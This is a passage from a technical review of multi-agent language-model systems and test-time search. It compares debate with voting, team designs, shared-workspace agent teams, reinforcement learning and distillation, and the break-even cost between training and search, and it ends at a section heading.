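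The average of −4.2 points describes only these nine studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose them by hand, six are sceptical audits, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Papers that introduce a new method can report very different results. One method beat the baselines in its original paper by 8.9 points but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit.

The averages also depend on which designs count as multi-agent. In the audit, Tran and Kiela's results average −0.7 points. Without their sequential design, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers closer to one agent refining its own work, the average is +0.2. Both figures include the unusual results at 100 tokens. The only study with a positive average (+2.0 points) compares teams with single agents at roughly similar compute but doesn't match them question by question.

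### Debate against a vote with equal tokens

To avoid these problems, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a new experiment with a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The model answered each question 16 times independently. From these answers he calculated the accuracy of votes over 1 to 16 samples and plotted it against the tokens each vote used. The curve gives a baseline for a team at any measured level of token use.

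Five agents debating over three rounds scored 56.7%, against 58.1% on the voting curve. The difference (debate minus voting) was −1.5 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5. An advantage for debate of more than 3.5 points is therefore unlikely, but the experiment doesn't show that debate is worse than voting. The debate used about 40% more tokens than the full 16-sample vote, so the comparison had to extend the curve beyond 16 samples. When more samples were later added to match all the tokens the debate used, the gap grew to 2.6 points.

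Another team design, the mixture of agents, scored clearly below the curve, by 7.2 points (interval −11.8 to −2.8). In this design, several agents answer, others rewrite those answers, and a final call combines them.

The debates also made wrong answers look more certain. After debating, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled much more often by the debate.

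Another test replaced every message with one about a different question, adjusted to the same length. The agents still scored 55.0%, 1.7 points less than with real messages, so most of the debate's accuracy didn't depend on the content of the agents' messages. Stopping after the first round and voting on those answers would have saved 78% of the tokens, with an estimated loss of less than one point.

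These tests used one small model from 2024 with no separate thinking mode. A stronger model might evaluate other agents' arguments better, so the result is a reason to test debate against voting on newer models but can't replace those tests.

### Tasks that need tools

On a question that fits in one prompt, a team has little work to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied tasks in which agents use tools over many steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

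- Independent agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without voting or comparing them.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and checks what they return.
- A decentralised team exchanges messages between equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents talk to each other.

The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. Two of the benchmarks lack results for one model, which was no longer available. The table gives the single agent's average score and the best and worst teams' relative change from that score.

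| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
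| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Over all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

The structure of the work explains much of the contrast. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news, another can search company filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. In the Minecraft task, an agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. Dividing these steps among several agents adds messages to a job that one agent finishes in three turns.

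Even in financial analysis, communication accounts for only part of the gain. Independent agents, which exchanged no messages, improved on the single agent by 57%, about seven tenths of the centralised team's gain. The rest of the gain could come from the orchestrator's planning or checking.

Coordination also takes many more turns. A single agent used 7.2 on average. Independent agents used 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues gave each system the same limit on total iterations and report equal budgets of reasoning tokens. But the hybrid team had nearly the same success rate as the single agent and only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens. By that measure, it must have used almost five times as many tokens, perhaps because the budget excludes some of what the agents read.

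### The 45% threshold and the spread of errors

Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. In their statistical model, adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and terminal work.

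However, each configuration on those two benchmarks was tested on only 20 tasks, so a single score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. If a single agent scores high partly by luck, its team will look worse by comparison, so noise alone can produce some of this pattern. The table's averages also include an exception. In office work, decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

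If the rule holds for newer models, teams have less room to improve on a single agent. GPT-5.4 nano, the small model in the committee experiment described earlier, solves 67% of the software-repair tasks alone, well above both the threshold and the 52.2% average here.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause in the record of a run, not the number of wrong final answers. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

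The difference is still a reason to check results before combining them. But it isn't evidence about majority voting, because the independent agents had no vote that could remove an isolated mistake. Error amplification also has no significant effect of its own once the statistical model accounts for the other measures of coordination, although it matters more when the single agent's score is high.

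The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in scores that it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that includes only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full model correctly predicts which of the five designs is best in 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from the same six benchmarks. Predicting scores on a new kind of task proved much harder.

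### When several agents help

The clearest case for a team is work whose parts need little from one another, especially when a single agent often fails. Such work still needs organisation. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that two coding agents working together do much worse than one agent with the same total workload. In May, CooperBench (2026) published further results on tasks that each consist of two software features:

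| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 56% |
| Two agents share only a code repository | 51% |
| Two agents also have a leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad | 61% |

Each row covers about 640 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 51% and 61%. The published summary doesn't give token counts, so part of the lead over one agent may come from extra compute.

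Teams can also help when one agent makes poor use of its own context. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging Qwen3's reasoning text before it wrote an answer. When they masked or replaced 30% of the text, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70% the team did better. The team did not lead at the highest levels of damage when they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences. The test is artificial, since real reasoning doesn't lose words at random, but it suggests that dividing a task can limit the spread of misleading text.

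If each agent holds facts that the others lack, communication can give them new information. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw evidence for the wrong candidate, and each also saw a different part of the evidence for the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote with nearly the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. But a random guess would have scored 25%, and a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% using only 777 tokens. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in just 6% of cases. It is much better to put all the evidence in one prompt, so a team makes sense only if the evidence is too long for that or can't be shared.

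An outside check can make revision worthwhile both for a team and for a single model revising its own work, so a fair test has to give the single agent the same check as the team. One of the largest leads in the audit, 96.5% against 57.0%, came from a comparison in which the two sides had different tools.

Mixing models is a less certain way to improve a team. Different models may make different mistakes, which should make a vote more reliable. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, adding Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B made errors less alike but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger model.

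A team may also be useful because it finds different things, even when it isn't more efficient. Anthropic compared a swarm of coordinating agents with independent agents in a search for software vulnerabilities. The swarm chose where to look, while each independent agent had an assigned area. In the code's core directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability, but they shared only 12 findings.

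## Teams that share measured progress

Debating agents have no reliable way to tell which of their answers is better. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that can measure their progress while they work. On three kinds of task, these teams beat the best of the same number of independent agents. This is the strongest evidence so far that agents with shared persistent state can do more than agents working separately.

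### A shared workspace without roles

A team consists of two to five copies of one model, all working on the same task at the same time. Each copy has its own context and private folder. No agent leads, and none has an assigned role. The agents share a log of findings that they can add to but not rewrite, a list of evidence against ideas, a record of scores, and a set of numbered slots. Their prompt sets out the procedure:

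1. Claim a slot by creating its folder. The file system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents get the same slot.
2. Write down an approach and read the others. If an agent with a lower number has already chosen the same approach, pick a different one.
3. Score every attempt and post findings with evidence. Spend some effort trying to disprove the leading idea.
4. Adopt another agent's method only if it is clearly better on a measured and reproduced result, if the current approach is blocked, or if the run is about to end. Even then, keep one real difference.
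5. After three attempts without a better score, switch to a structurally different approach.

The harness enforces only the slots, and the agents have to follow the other rules themselves. Slots are useful because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started a software project together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

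Park and colleagues list this prompt only for teams. The prompt also includes a rule against stopping early, so part of the teams' lead could come from better instructions. Testing a single agent with the same rules about persistence and switching would show how much.

### Twenty-five games

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Newer models solve this benchmark, so a weaker model leaves more room to see what communication adds. When the benchmark was released, no frontier model scored above 0.5% on the official leaderboard, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. On each level, every agent could take up to five times as many actions as the human baseline. For each game, Park and colleagues ran 64 single agents and 20 teams of each size. A team solves a game if at least one member completes every level.

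| Agents | Games solved by the team | Games solved by the best of as many independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

All the successes of the five-agent teams came from four games.

| Game | Single runs that solved it | Best of five independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 of 64 | 39.9% | 100% |
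| LP85 | 0 of 64 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 15% |

LP85 is the most convincing case. A single agent failed in all 64 runs, so its true success rate could be as high as about 4.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even at that rate, five independent agents would solve the game only about 21% of the time, far below the team's 65%.

The estimate that 33 independent agents would match the team is much less certain. It comes from calculating how often 33 runs drawn from the 64 would include a success. Such a group would solve AR25 and SB26 about half the time, more often than the team, but would never solve LP85. The estimate depends heavily on one lucky run in each of the two games it could solve. Two successes in each would have lowered the estimate to 21 agents, while no number of agents could have matched the team if there had been none.

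Teams also made progress in games that they didn't finish. The five-agent teams got further than the best of five independent agents on 18 of the 25 games. On the other seven, they fell short by at most 0.85 levels on average. The average member of a five-agent team also scored 8.9% on the official score, which rewards using few actions, compared with 3.8% for an independent agent. Each member has to play every level itself, but it can read which moves worked for the others.

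The harness also paused any team member that got too far ahead of the slowest one. During the pause, the agent could study the game and exchange notes without using actions. Independent agents had no such pauses, and no experiment measured the effect of the pauses.

### The coordination cost and the crossover

Agents use tokens to communicate. By the end of the runs, a team of three had used about 8 million output tokens and a team of five about 24 million, nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents.

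Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents solved more games than teams did. Beyond that point, teams needed fewer tokens to reach a given solve rate. For solve rates above 1%, three independent agents needed 2.7 times as many tokens as a team of three, and five needed 2.1 times as many as a team of five. Only larger groups of independent agents matched the teams' final solve rates, and they used 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three and 4.9 times as many as the team of five.

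The last figure may be too favourable to teams. Five independent agents used a little over half as many tokens as the team's 24 million, so 33 would use only about three and a half times the team's total. The published ratio may count the team's tokens only up to its last success. All these figures also leave out input tokens, which include everything team members read from one another.

Park and colleagues then changed the number of actions on LP85 and SB26. The table shows how often each group completed the whole game.

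| Agents | Actions per agent | LP85 | SB26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of five | normal | 65% | 15% |
| Best of five independent agents | normal | 0% | about 8% |
| One agent | five times normal | at most 10% | 0% |
| One agent | normal | 0% | about 2% |
| Team of five | one fifth of normal | 0% | 0% |

With the same total number of actions, the team beat both the independent agents and the single agent with a longer run. But when the team had to split one agent's normal budget, it did worse than that agent and never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26.

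The split was especially harsh in these games because one fifth of the normal limit is only the human baseline, and each member has to discover the rules and play the levels within its own allowance. Park and colleagues chose these two games because communication helped in them, so the results don't show how often a team would beat a longer single run.

A similar crossover appears in work on a single program. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a system in which one model call, the advisor, assigns experiments to workers. The system had a total budget of a billion tokens to make a program run in fewer cycles on a simulated processor.

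| Workers | Cycles after a quarter of the budget | Cycles after the full budget | Hours for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,151 | 1,109 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 1,149 | 1,112 | 39.0 |
| 7 | 1,488 | 1,113 | 18.3 |
| 15 | 1,325 | 1,107 | 14.8 |

The larger groups caught up with the single worker but gained no meaningful lead, so the only benefit of extra workers here was saving time. This single worker is a stronger baseline than the single agent in the games because it starts each trial with a fresh context and gets assignments based on a summary of all earlier results.

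### Packing shapes and compressing a classifier

Park and colleagues also tested agents on two tasks that take hours or days. In polyomino packing, agents write a program that fits between 100 and 10,000 small shapes made of squares into as small a rectangle as possible. The program has two seconds per case, and its score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. In the other task, agents build a classifier for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They must make the compressed program and its weights as small as possible while maintaining at least 99.4% accuracy.

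| Task and model | Runs | Best single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 60 single agents, 20 teams of three | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, up to 72 hours | 12 single agents, 2 teams of four | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6, up to 72 hours | 12 single agents, 2 teams of four | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | 4 single agents, 1 team of four | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

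In the three-hour test, both sides had 60 agents in total and the same time limit. In the 72-hour tests, the single agents had more total time than the teams and still lost. But the packing scores come from the best run on each side, so they show what a team can achieve rather than its typical result. Results vary a great deal between runs. For example, the best three-hour Sonnet team beat the best 72-hour one.

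The previous packing record was 0.894, set by a team of four Opus 4.6 agents in *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). That team had web search, and reached only 0.842 without it. Park and colleagues didn't allow their agents to use the internet.

The log of the record run shows how the agents built on one another's work. Agent 1 first placed shapes in rows, then along the upper edge of the packed area. Agent 2 put each shape in the lowest free position. Both methods stalled near 0.80 because they left enclosed gaps that later shapes couldn't fill.

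Agent 1 then proposed choosing the position where a shape touches the most occupied squares. Its version was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. Agent 2 rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and made it faster. That raised the score to almost 0.87. Agent 2 then found a way to try every orientation of each shape within the time limit, which took the score past 0.90. Agent 3 counted contact with the rectangle's walls as well, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

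The strongest single agent also tried the contact idea, and other teams considered searching all orientations but ran into the time limit. The record therefore depended on both sharing a good idea and making it fast enough to use.

The classifier team trailed for about the first hour, passed the best human result of 2,461 bytes after about 20 hours, and finished 20% below it. One of its last advances started from agent 1's 1,993-byte classifier, when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. Agent 1 combined its design with agent 2's final layer to reach 1,959 bytes, and agent 2 then removed two more bytes. If every agent had switched completely to the leading version, the team would have missed that combination.

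The team was run only once, so the evidence that communication helped rests on the size of the gap between the team and the best single agent. The accuracy is also less certain than the file size. The final classifier got 9,941 of the 10,000 test images right, one more than it needed. Agents could check candidates against the same test images repeatedly, and chance alone would shift the count by about eight images on a new test of the same size. The single agents had the same access, so this affects the claim of 99.4% accuracy more than the comparison between the team and the single agents.

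### A task without a running score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents no such reliable score, because the official tests run only after the agents finish. Some tasks come with public checks, but these can miss important requirements. In one mailing-list setup task, the public check tests whether people can subscribe, while the official tests also cover delivering announcements and unsubscribing.

With Sonnet 4.6, single agents solved 52.5% of the 89 tasks on average. Two independent agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either succeeded, and a team of two solved 60.7%. Park and colleagues treat this as a case where communication did not beat independent attempts.

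The last two figures differ by only about one and a half tasks, and the comparison favours the independent agents. They hand in two results, and a task counts as solved if either passes, whereas the team hands in only one. Picking one of the two independent results at random would give an expected score of 52.5%, 8 points below the team's. The team nearly matched perfect selection between two independent results without needing a selector. The baseline for this use would be two attempts plus a model that chooses between them, which the experiment didn't include.

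### Is measured progress the explanation?

Park and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of a task that requires several improvements in a row. Suppose agent A needs 1 hour for the first improvement and 9 for the second, while agent B needs 8 hours and then 2. Working alone, each takes 10 hours. If B can start from A's first improvement, the team takes 1 + 2 = 3 hours.

In general, let X(i, j) be the time that agent i needs for improvement j. The completion times are

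T(independent) = the smallest, over all agents i, of X(i, 1) + X(i, 2) + … + X(i, m),

T(team) = the smallest X(i, 1) + the smallest X(i, 2) + … + the smallest X(i, m).

A team that shares its progress is never slower than the same agents working separately, provided that a score identifies each improvement correctly, agents can adopt it without losing time, and they search independently afterwards. The team's advantage grows with the number of improvements needed. For example, a task might need ten successive improvements, each taking one agent an hour on average at a constant rate of discovery. If five agents work separately for five hours each, the chance that at least one finishes is about 15%. If they share each improvement, the chance that the team finishes is above 99.9%. The team's chance drops to 54% if the agents duplicate so much work that they search only as fast as two agents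 would, and to 3% if they all do the same thing, which is worse than working separately.

Several results fit this account. In the games, the five-agent team got within five levels of the end 1.2 times as often as independent attempts, and solved the whole game 3.6 times as often. On Terminal-Bench, where agents often can't verify intermediate steps, the team had no lead over independent attempts. Qu and colleagues found that four agents sharing files beat the best of four independent runs on three tasks. In their version of the processor task, 36% of attempts started from another agent's program. These attempts set a new best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. The difference may partly reflect which programs the agents chose to copy.

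But the model doesn't explain why the team did better than a single longer run. If the rate of discovery were constant, one agent given five times as long would be exactly as likely to finish as a team of five. On LP85, the team solved the game 65% of the time and the longer run at most 10%. The single agent's rate of discovery must therefore have fallen as it continued, perhaps because it was caught in an attractor. Part of the team's advantage may come from its agents having separate histories, which lets one find what a stuck one misses.

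Later work supports this. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, let four agents read one another's programs and scores in a programming contest until progress stalled. Another 30 attempts per agent then improved the best score by 1.4%. When the agents instead discarded everything except the best program, the same number of attempts improved it by 9.2% and cost less. Each figure is an average of three runs, and results varied widely, but discarding earlier work also helped a single agent and four agents working independently.

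*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) got a similar benefit without messages between agents. Its method starts several copies of an agent from the same files with empty contexts, runs them for a fixed time and continues from the one with the highest score. On 13 tasks with equal compute, its average normalised score was 44.4% higher than that of the best of several independent runs. Park and colleagues had no baseline that used only restarts and selection, so it's unclear how much their teams gained from messages.

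Communication may not help even when agents have a score and a large budget. Tan and colleagues compared communicating and independent agents at equal cost before any reset. The communicating agents led by 13% on one task but were slightly behind on another, although both tasks had exact scores. The comparison came after only about a quarter of the budget, so the trailing team might still have caught up. The most direct test of the score's effect would be to run the same packing teams with the score visible, hidden or deliberately noisy.

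### Roles, mixed models and noisy scores

Park and colleagues used one communication method, identical models and no assigned roles. Zhang and colleagues tested a central role by removing the advisor's assignments from their system, and progress fell by between 10% and 84% across four comparisons. They also examined CORAL, whose agents coordinate only through shared files. Two of its agents built the same feature from the same program, then overlapped again on the next feature even though one of them had posted a note claiming it.

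Roles don't always help, however. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, assigning teams or a chief executive made little difference. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a single agent with memory replaced a six-role team on ARC-AGI-3 and scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5.

How much agents read may matter as much as their roles. When Zhang and colleagues let workers see the full record and one another's programs, a single run of a billion tokens ended at 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 when each worker saw only its own task. Every agent in Park and colleagues' teams can read the whole log.

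Sharing complete solutions can hurt teams that mix different models. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 11 optimisation tasks with exact scores. When agents read one another's complete solutions, their proposals became more alike within one round. In three of the designs, this slightly helped teams of identical models but hurt mixed teams, which lost the variety they had started with. Ann and colleagues suggest sharing scores or short descriptions instead, but didn't test this. Agent 2 rebuilt the contact method from a log entry, which is one example of how it can work.

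Sharing could hurt when scores are noisy, because the program with the highest score may only have been lucky. A team might all switch to that program, while independent agents would keep their different ones. The rule that a result must be reproduced before others adopt it should reduce this risk, but the packing and classifier tasks barely test the rule because their test cases are fixed.

Park and colleagues also did not try teams larger than five. In Anthropic's game-building project, which also used Sonnet 4.6, the share of code changes that agents managed to merge fell steeply as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. Newer models merged most of their changes, but some did so mainly by working only in their own files.

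## When changing the weights is the better use of compute

A search run doesn't change its models' weights, however much the agents write in their shared log. The loop can give a model new text, including test results and outside facts, but it can't change how the model responds to a given prompt. Training puts a lesson into the weights, so later calls can use it without reading it again.

### Is there a ceiling on search?

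One view is that search may reduce the number of attempts needed, but can only find answers that the model already has some chance of producing from the question alone. The other view is that stored results lead to prompts that make new answers likely.

The first view is almost always true if taken literally, but it isn't very useful. Sampling gives almost every token some chance, so almost any text has a probability above zero. But sampling will only find a text in practice if its probability is high enough for a realistic budget. Suppose a solution needs three ideas, and the model has each one independently in one attempt out of 1,000. All three appear together in about one attempt in a billion. A loop that can recognise and store each idea needs about 3,000 attempts. The model could always have produced the answer, but independent sampling would have needed far too many attempts to find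 it. The loop loses this advantage if nothing in it can recognise partial progress.

An experiment could separate the two views. Researchers would pick problems that independent sampling fails to solve even at a very large k, then run a loop on them with the same weights and compute. After a success, they would sample many new answers from the state stored just before it and the same number from the question alone. A much higher success rate from the stored state would support the second view. Notes from a different problem would serve as a control.

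The evidence differs by kind of loop. In the language-only loops that Rance and colleagues tested, those using a single model did not consistently reach higher coverage than the same number of independent answers. Mixing models did raise coverage, but it also added other weights, so this doesn't isolate the effect of stored results.

Loops with a running score have done better. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on writing a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The best of 25,600 independent attempts ran in 5,352 microseconds. When the same frozen model could start from its earlier programs, the best of the same number of attempts ran in 2,061 microseconds. Together with the game that no single agent solved, this result supports the second view for tasks where the loop can measure progress.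 In both cases, the loop also received information from outside the model, from a timer or the game.

### Does training raise the ceiling?

Researchers also test whether reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model give new answers or only makes existing ones more likely, usually by measuring coverage over many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tests factual recall, the trained models clearly led at up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed towards 256. In both cases, training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. A frozen model with a good verifier and enough samples could find most of them too.

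Tasks with tools may be different. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt. Some of their questions need two searches in sequence, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't look up the second fact, however many attempts it gets.

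Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 200 search problems in two ways, by fine-tuning on expert search runs and by RL with a reward for correct answers. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Questions | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
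| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that RL gave the agent new abilities on chained questions. The RL version solved five chained questions that the original never solved and failed on one that the original did solve, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Fine-tuning also added five mathematics problems to those the agent solved, even though the training data contained no mathematics, which suggests how much these counts can vary. The paper's analysis also found that RL mainly shifted probability between strategies the model already had.

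The difference between the two kinds of training is more convincing. Nine chained questions were solvable only after RL, and one only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made the attempts much more alike. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model used about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 before training and 46 after RL. This is a reason to measure a trained model's coverage, as well as its accuracy on one attempt, before running a search loop on it.

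### Moving a loop into the weights

A loop's successful runs can be used to train a model to work without the loop, which is a form of distillation. *CarePilot* (Ghosh, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) applied this to tasks in healthcare software, such as opening a scan, marking a region and exporting the result. Each task takes 8 to 24 steps, and the model chooses each step based on a screenshot.

1. An actor proposes the next action. It can use tools that read text and find buttons on the screen, and it has a short-term and a long-term memory.
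2. A critic, which is the same 7-billion-parameter model with a different prompt, accepts the action or explains what is wrong with it.
3. The researchers keep only the successful runs, with the critic's corrections included, and fine-tune the actor on them.
4. At inference they drop the critic, and the actor works alone with its tools and memory.

The first two columns of numbers are the paper's results on 315 test tasks. The last divides the time by the success rate.

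| Method | Time per task | Tasks completed | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | about 20 s | 8.5% | 235 s |
| Actor and critic in a loop | about 150 s | 42.5% | 353 s |
| Trained actor alone | about 90 s | 48.9% | 184 s |

The trained actor completed more tasks than the loop and took 40% less time. But it learned from human answers as well as from the loop, because the critic could compare each action with a reference run recorded by human annotators while the researchers collected training data. The loop had no reference runs at inference. A task also counts as complete only if every action matches the annotators' label, which favours a model trained on labels of the same kind. Fine-tuning directly on the reference runs, with no critic, would show how much the loop contributed.

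Distillation can also replace a debate among several agents with a single answer from one model. *AgentArk* (2026) trains a model on the debating agents' reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one version of this training took about eight hours on a single H100 chip, not counting the debates that produced the data.

Training can be combined with the loop. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to play all five roles in a search system and kept the roles at inference. The reward after each round was how much the answer had improved. The system averaged 50.1 on seven question sets, measured by word overlap with the right answer, while a single agent trained by RL averaged 43.9. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the system scored 15.2 points lower on questions that need several facts. The system makes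 more model calls per question than the single agent, so part of its lead may come from extra compute.

### Training and search on the same proofs

The training-free Olympiad pipeline showed that a loop can get a general model to produce complete proofs. Moshkov and colleagues ran a similar loop with and without specialised training, so the effect of the loop can be compared with that of the training. The table gives the outside jury's scores, out of 210, on their 30 development problems. The first two columns count only proofs that the loop's verifier accepted. The last column also counts the best remaining proof for each unsolved problem.

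| Model in the loop | After one round | After eight rounds | With a proof for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned on proofs and checks | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Trained by RL to write proofs | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

Fine-tuning doubled the score after one round of search, but seven more rounds added 111 points to the general release's score and left it only two points behind the fine-tuned version. The general release reached 72 after its second round, so fine-tuning saved about one round. It may not have saved any tokens, because the fine-tuned version wrote about five times as many as the general release in a separate test with equal numbers of attempts. RL had a more lasting effect, and the RL version led the general release by 18 points in the last column.

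Training was most useful for producing models that solve different problems. With 128 first-round attempts per problem, the RL version's best proofs earned 135 points. Doubling its attempts raised the score to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead used about as many tokens as the doubling and raised the score to 159.

### Updating the weights during the search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the model on one problem while searching for its solution, an approach between a search loop with frozen weights and ordinary training. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 candidate programs, most of them starting from stored earlier ones, and the harness scores them. An update to a small set of added weights then makes the best candidates more likely. A run costs about $500. The trained model doesn't need to be good at anything else, because the goal is to find the single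 best program.

On the kernel task, the researchers tested the stored programs and the weight updates separately. The table shows the best kernel's runtime in microseconds, so lower is better. The best human entry took 1,371.

| | No stored programs | Stored programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updated weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Weight updates achieved almost nothing when every attempt had to start from scratch. Stored programs gave most of the improvement, and weight updates then cut the remaining runtime by 42%. Almost all the benefit of training came from an objective that strongly favors the highest-scoring candidates. Ordinary RL raises the average score, but a search needs only one excellent result. With stored programs and the ordinary RL objective, the runtime was 1,986, barely better than with fixed weights.

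All four runs used the same number of attempts but not the same compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates the compute used by GRPO, a common RL method. For a model with N weights, generating a token takes 2N operations, the update takes another 6N, and comparing the new model with the original takes another 2N. A token used for training takes about five times as much compute as one that is only generated. If the same ratio holds here, the frozen model could have had up to five times as many attempts for the same compute. The extra attempts might not have closed the gap, because the frozen model's scores had stopped improving, but the experiment didn't test this.

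The method set new records on several problems in mathematics, programming and biology. It failed to beat the best human entry on a second kernel task, and it fell short of AlphaEvolve's bound on one inequality. It also needs a graded score, because if every attempt at a proof fails, the update has no better attempt to reinforce.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that training costs F, the search loop costs s per problem, and the trained model costs t. For Q problems, the loop costs sQ and the trained model costs F + tQ. The two are equal when

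Q = F / (s − t),

that is, the training cost divided by the saving per problem. Training pays only after more than Q problems.

As an invented example, suppose training costs $50,000, the loop costs $2.00 per problem and the trained model costs $0.20 per problem. The trained model saves $1.80 per problem, so the break-even number of problems, Q, is about 27,800. For 10,000 problems, the loop costs $20,000 and the trained model costs $52,000, including training. For 100,000 problems, the loop costs $200,000 and the trained model costs $70,000.

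The number of problems needed to recover the cost of training varies widely. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the weights fixed and puts lessons from earlier attempts into the prompt, at about $0.02 per mathematics problem. The paper compares this with a smaller model that cost about $10,000 to train and $0.005 per problem to run. At a saving of 1.5 cents per problem, training would pay for itself after about 667,000 problems, or later if the fixed cost of servers for the trained model is included. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) describes training a small model for one subject area with $40 of calls to larger models, not counting the researchers' own hardware. If that model also saved 1.5 cents per problem, the $40 would be recovered after about 2,700 problems.

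The more compute each search uses, the fewer problems it takes for training to match the total compute spent on searching. The Olympiad system used about 4,785 GPU-hours on six competition problems, or roughly 800 each. Its RL training ran on 1,088 GPUs. If we assume that training took a week, it used about 183,000 GPU-hours, as much as searches on about 230 such problems.

The compute counted for training should also include failed runs. Chen and colleagues trained their single-agent baseline ten times, and in nine of the runs its score had collapsed to almost zero by step 1,000. Only one had collapsed by step 200, so saving early versions of the model limits the wasted compute. None of the ten runs of their five-role system collapsed.

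### What the rule leaves out

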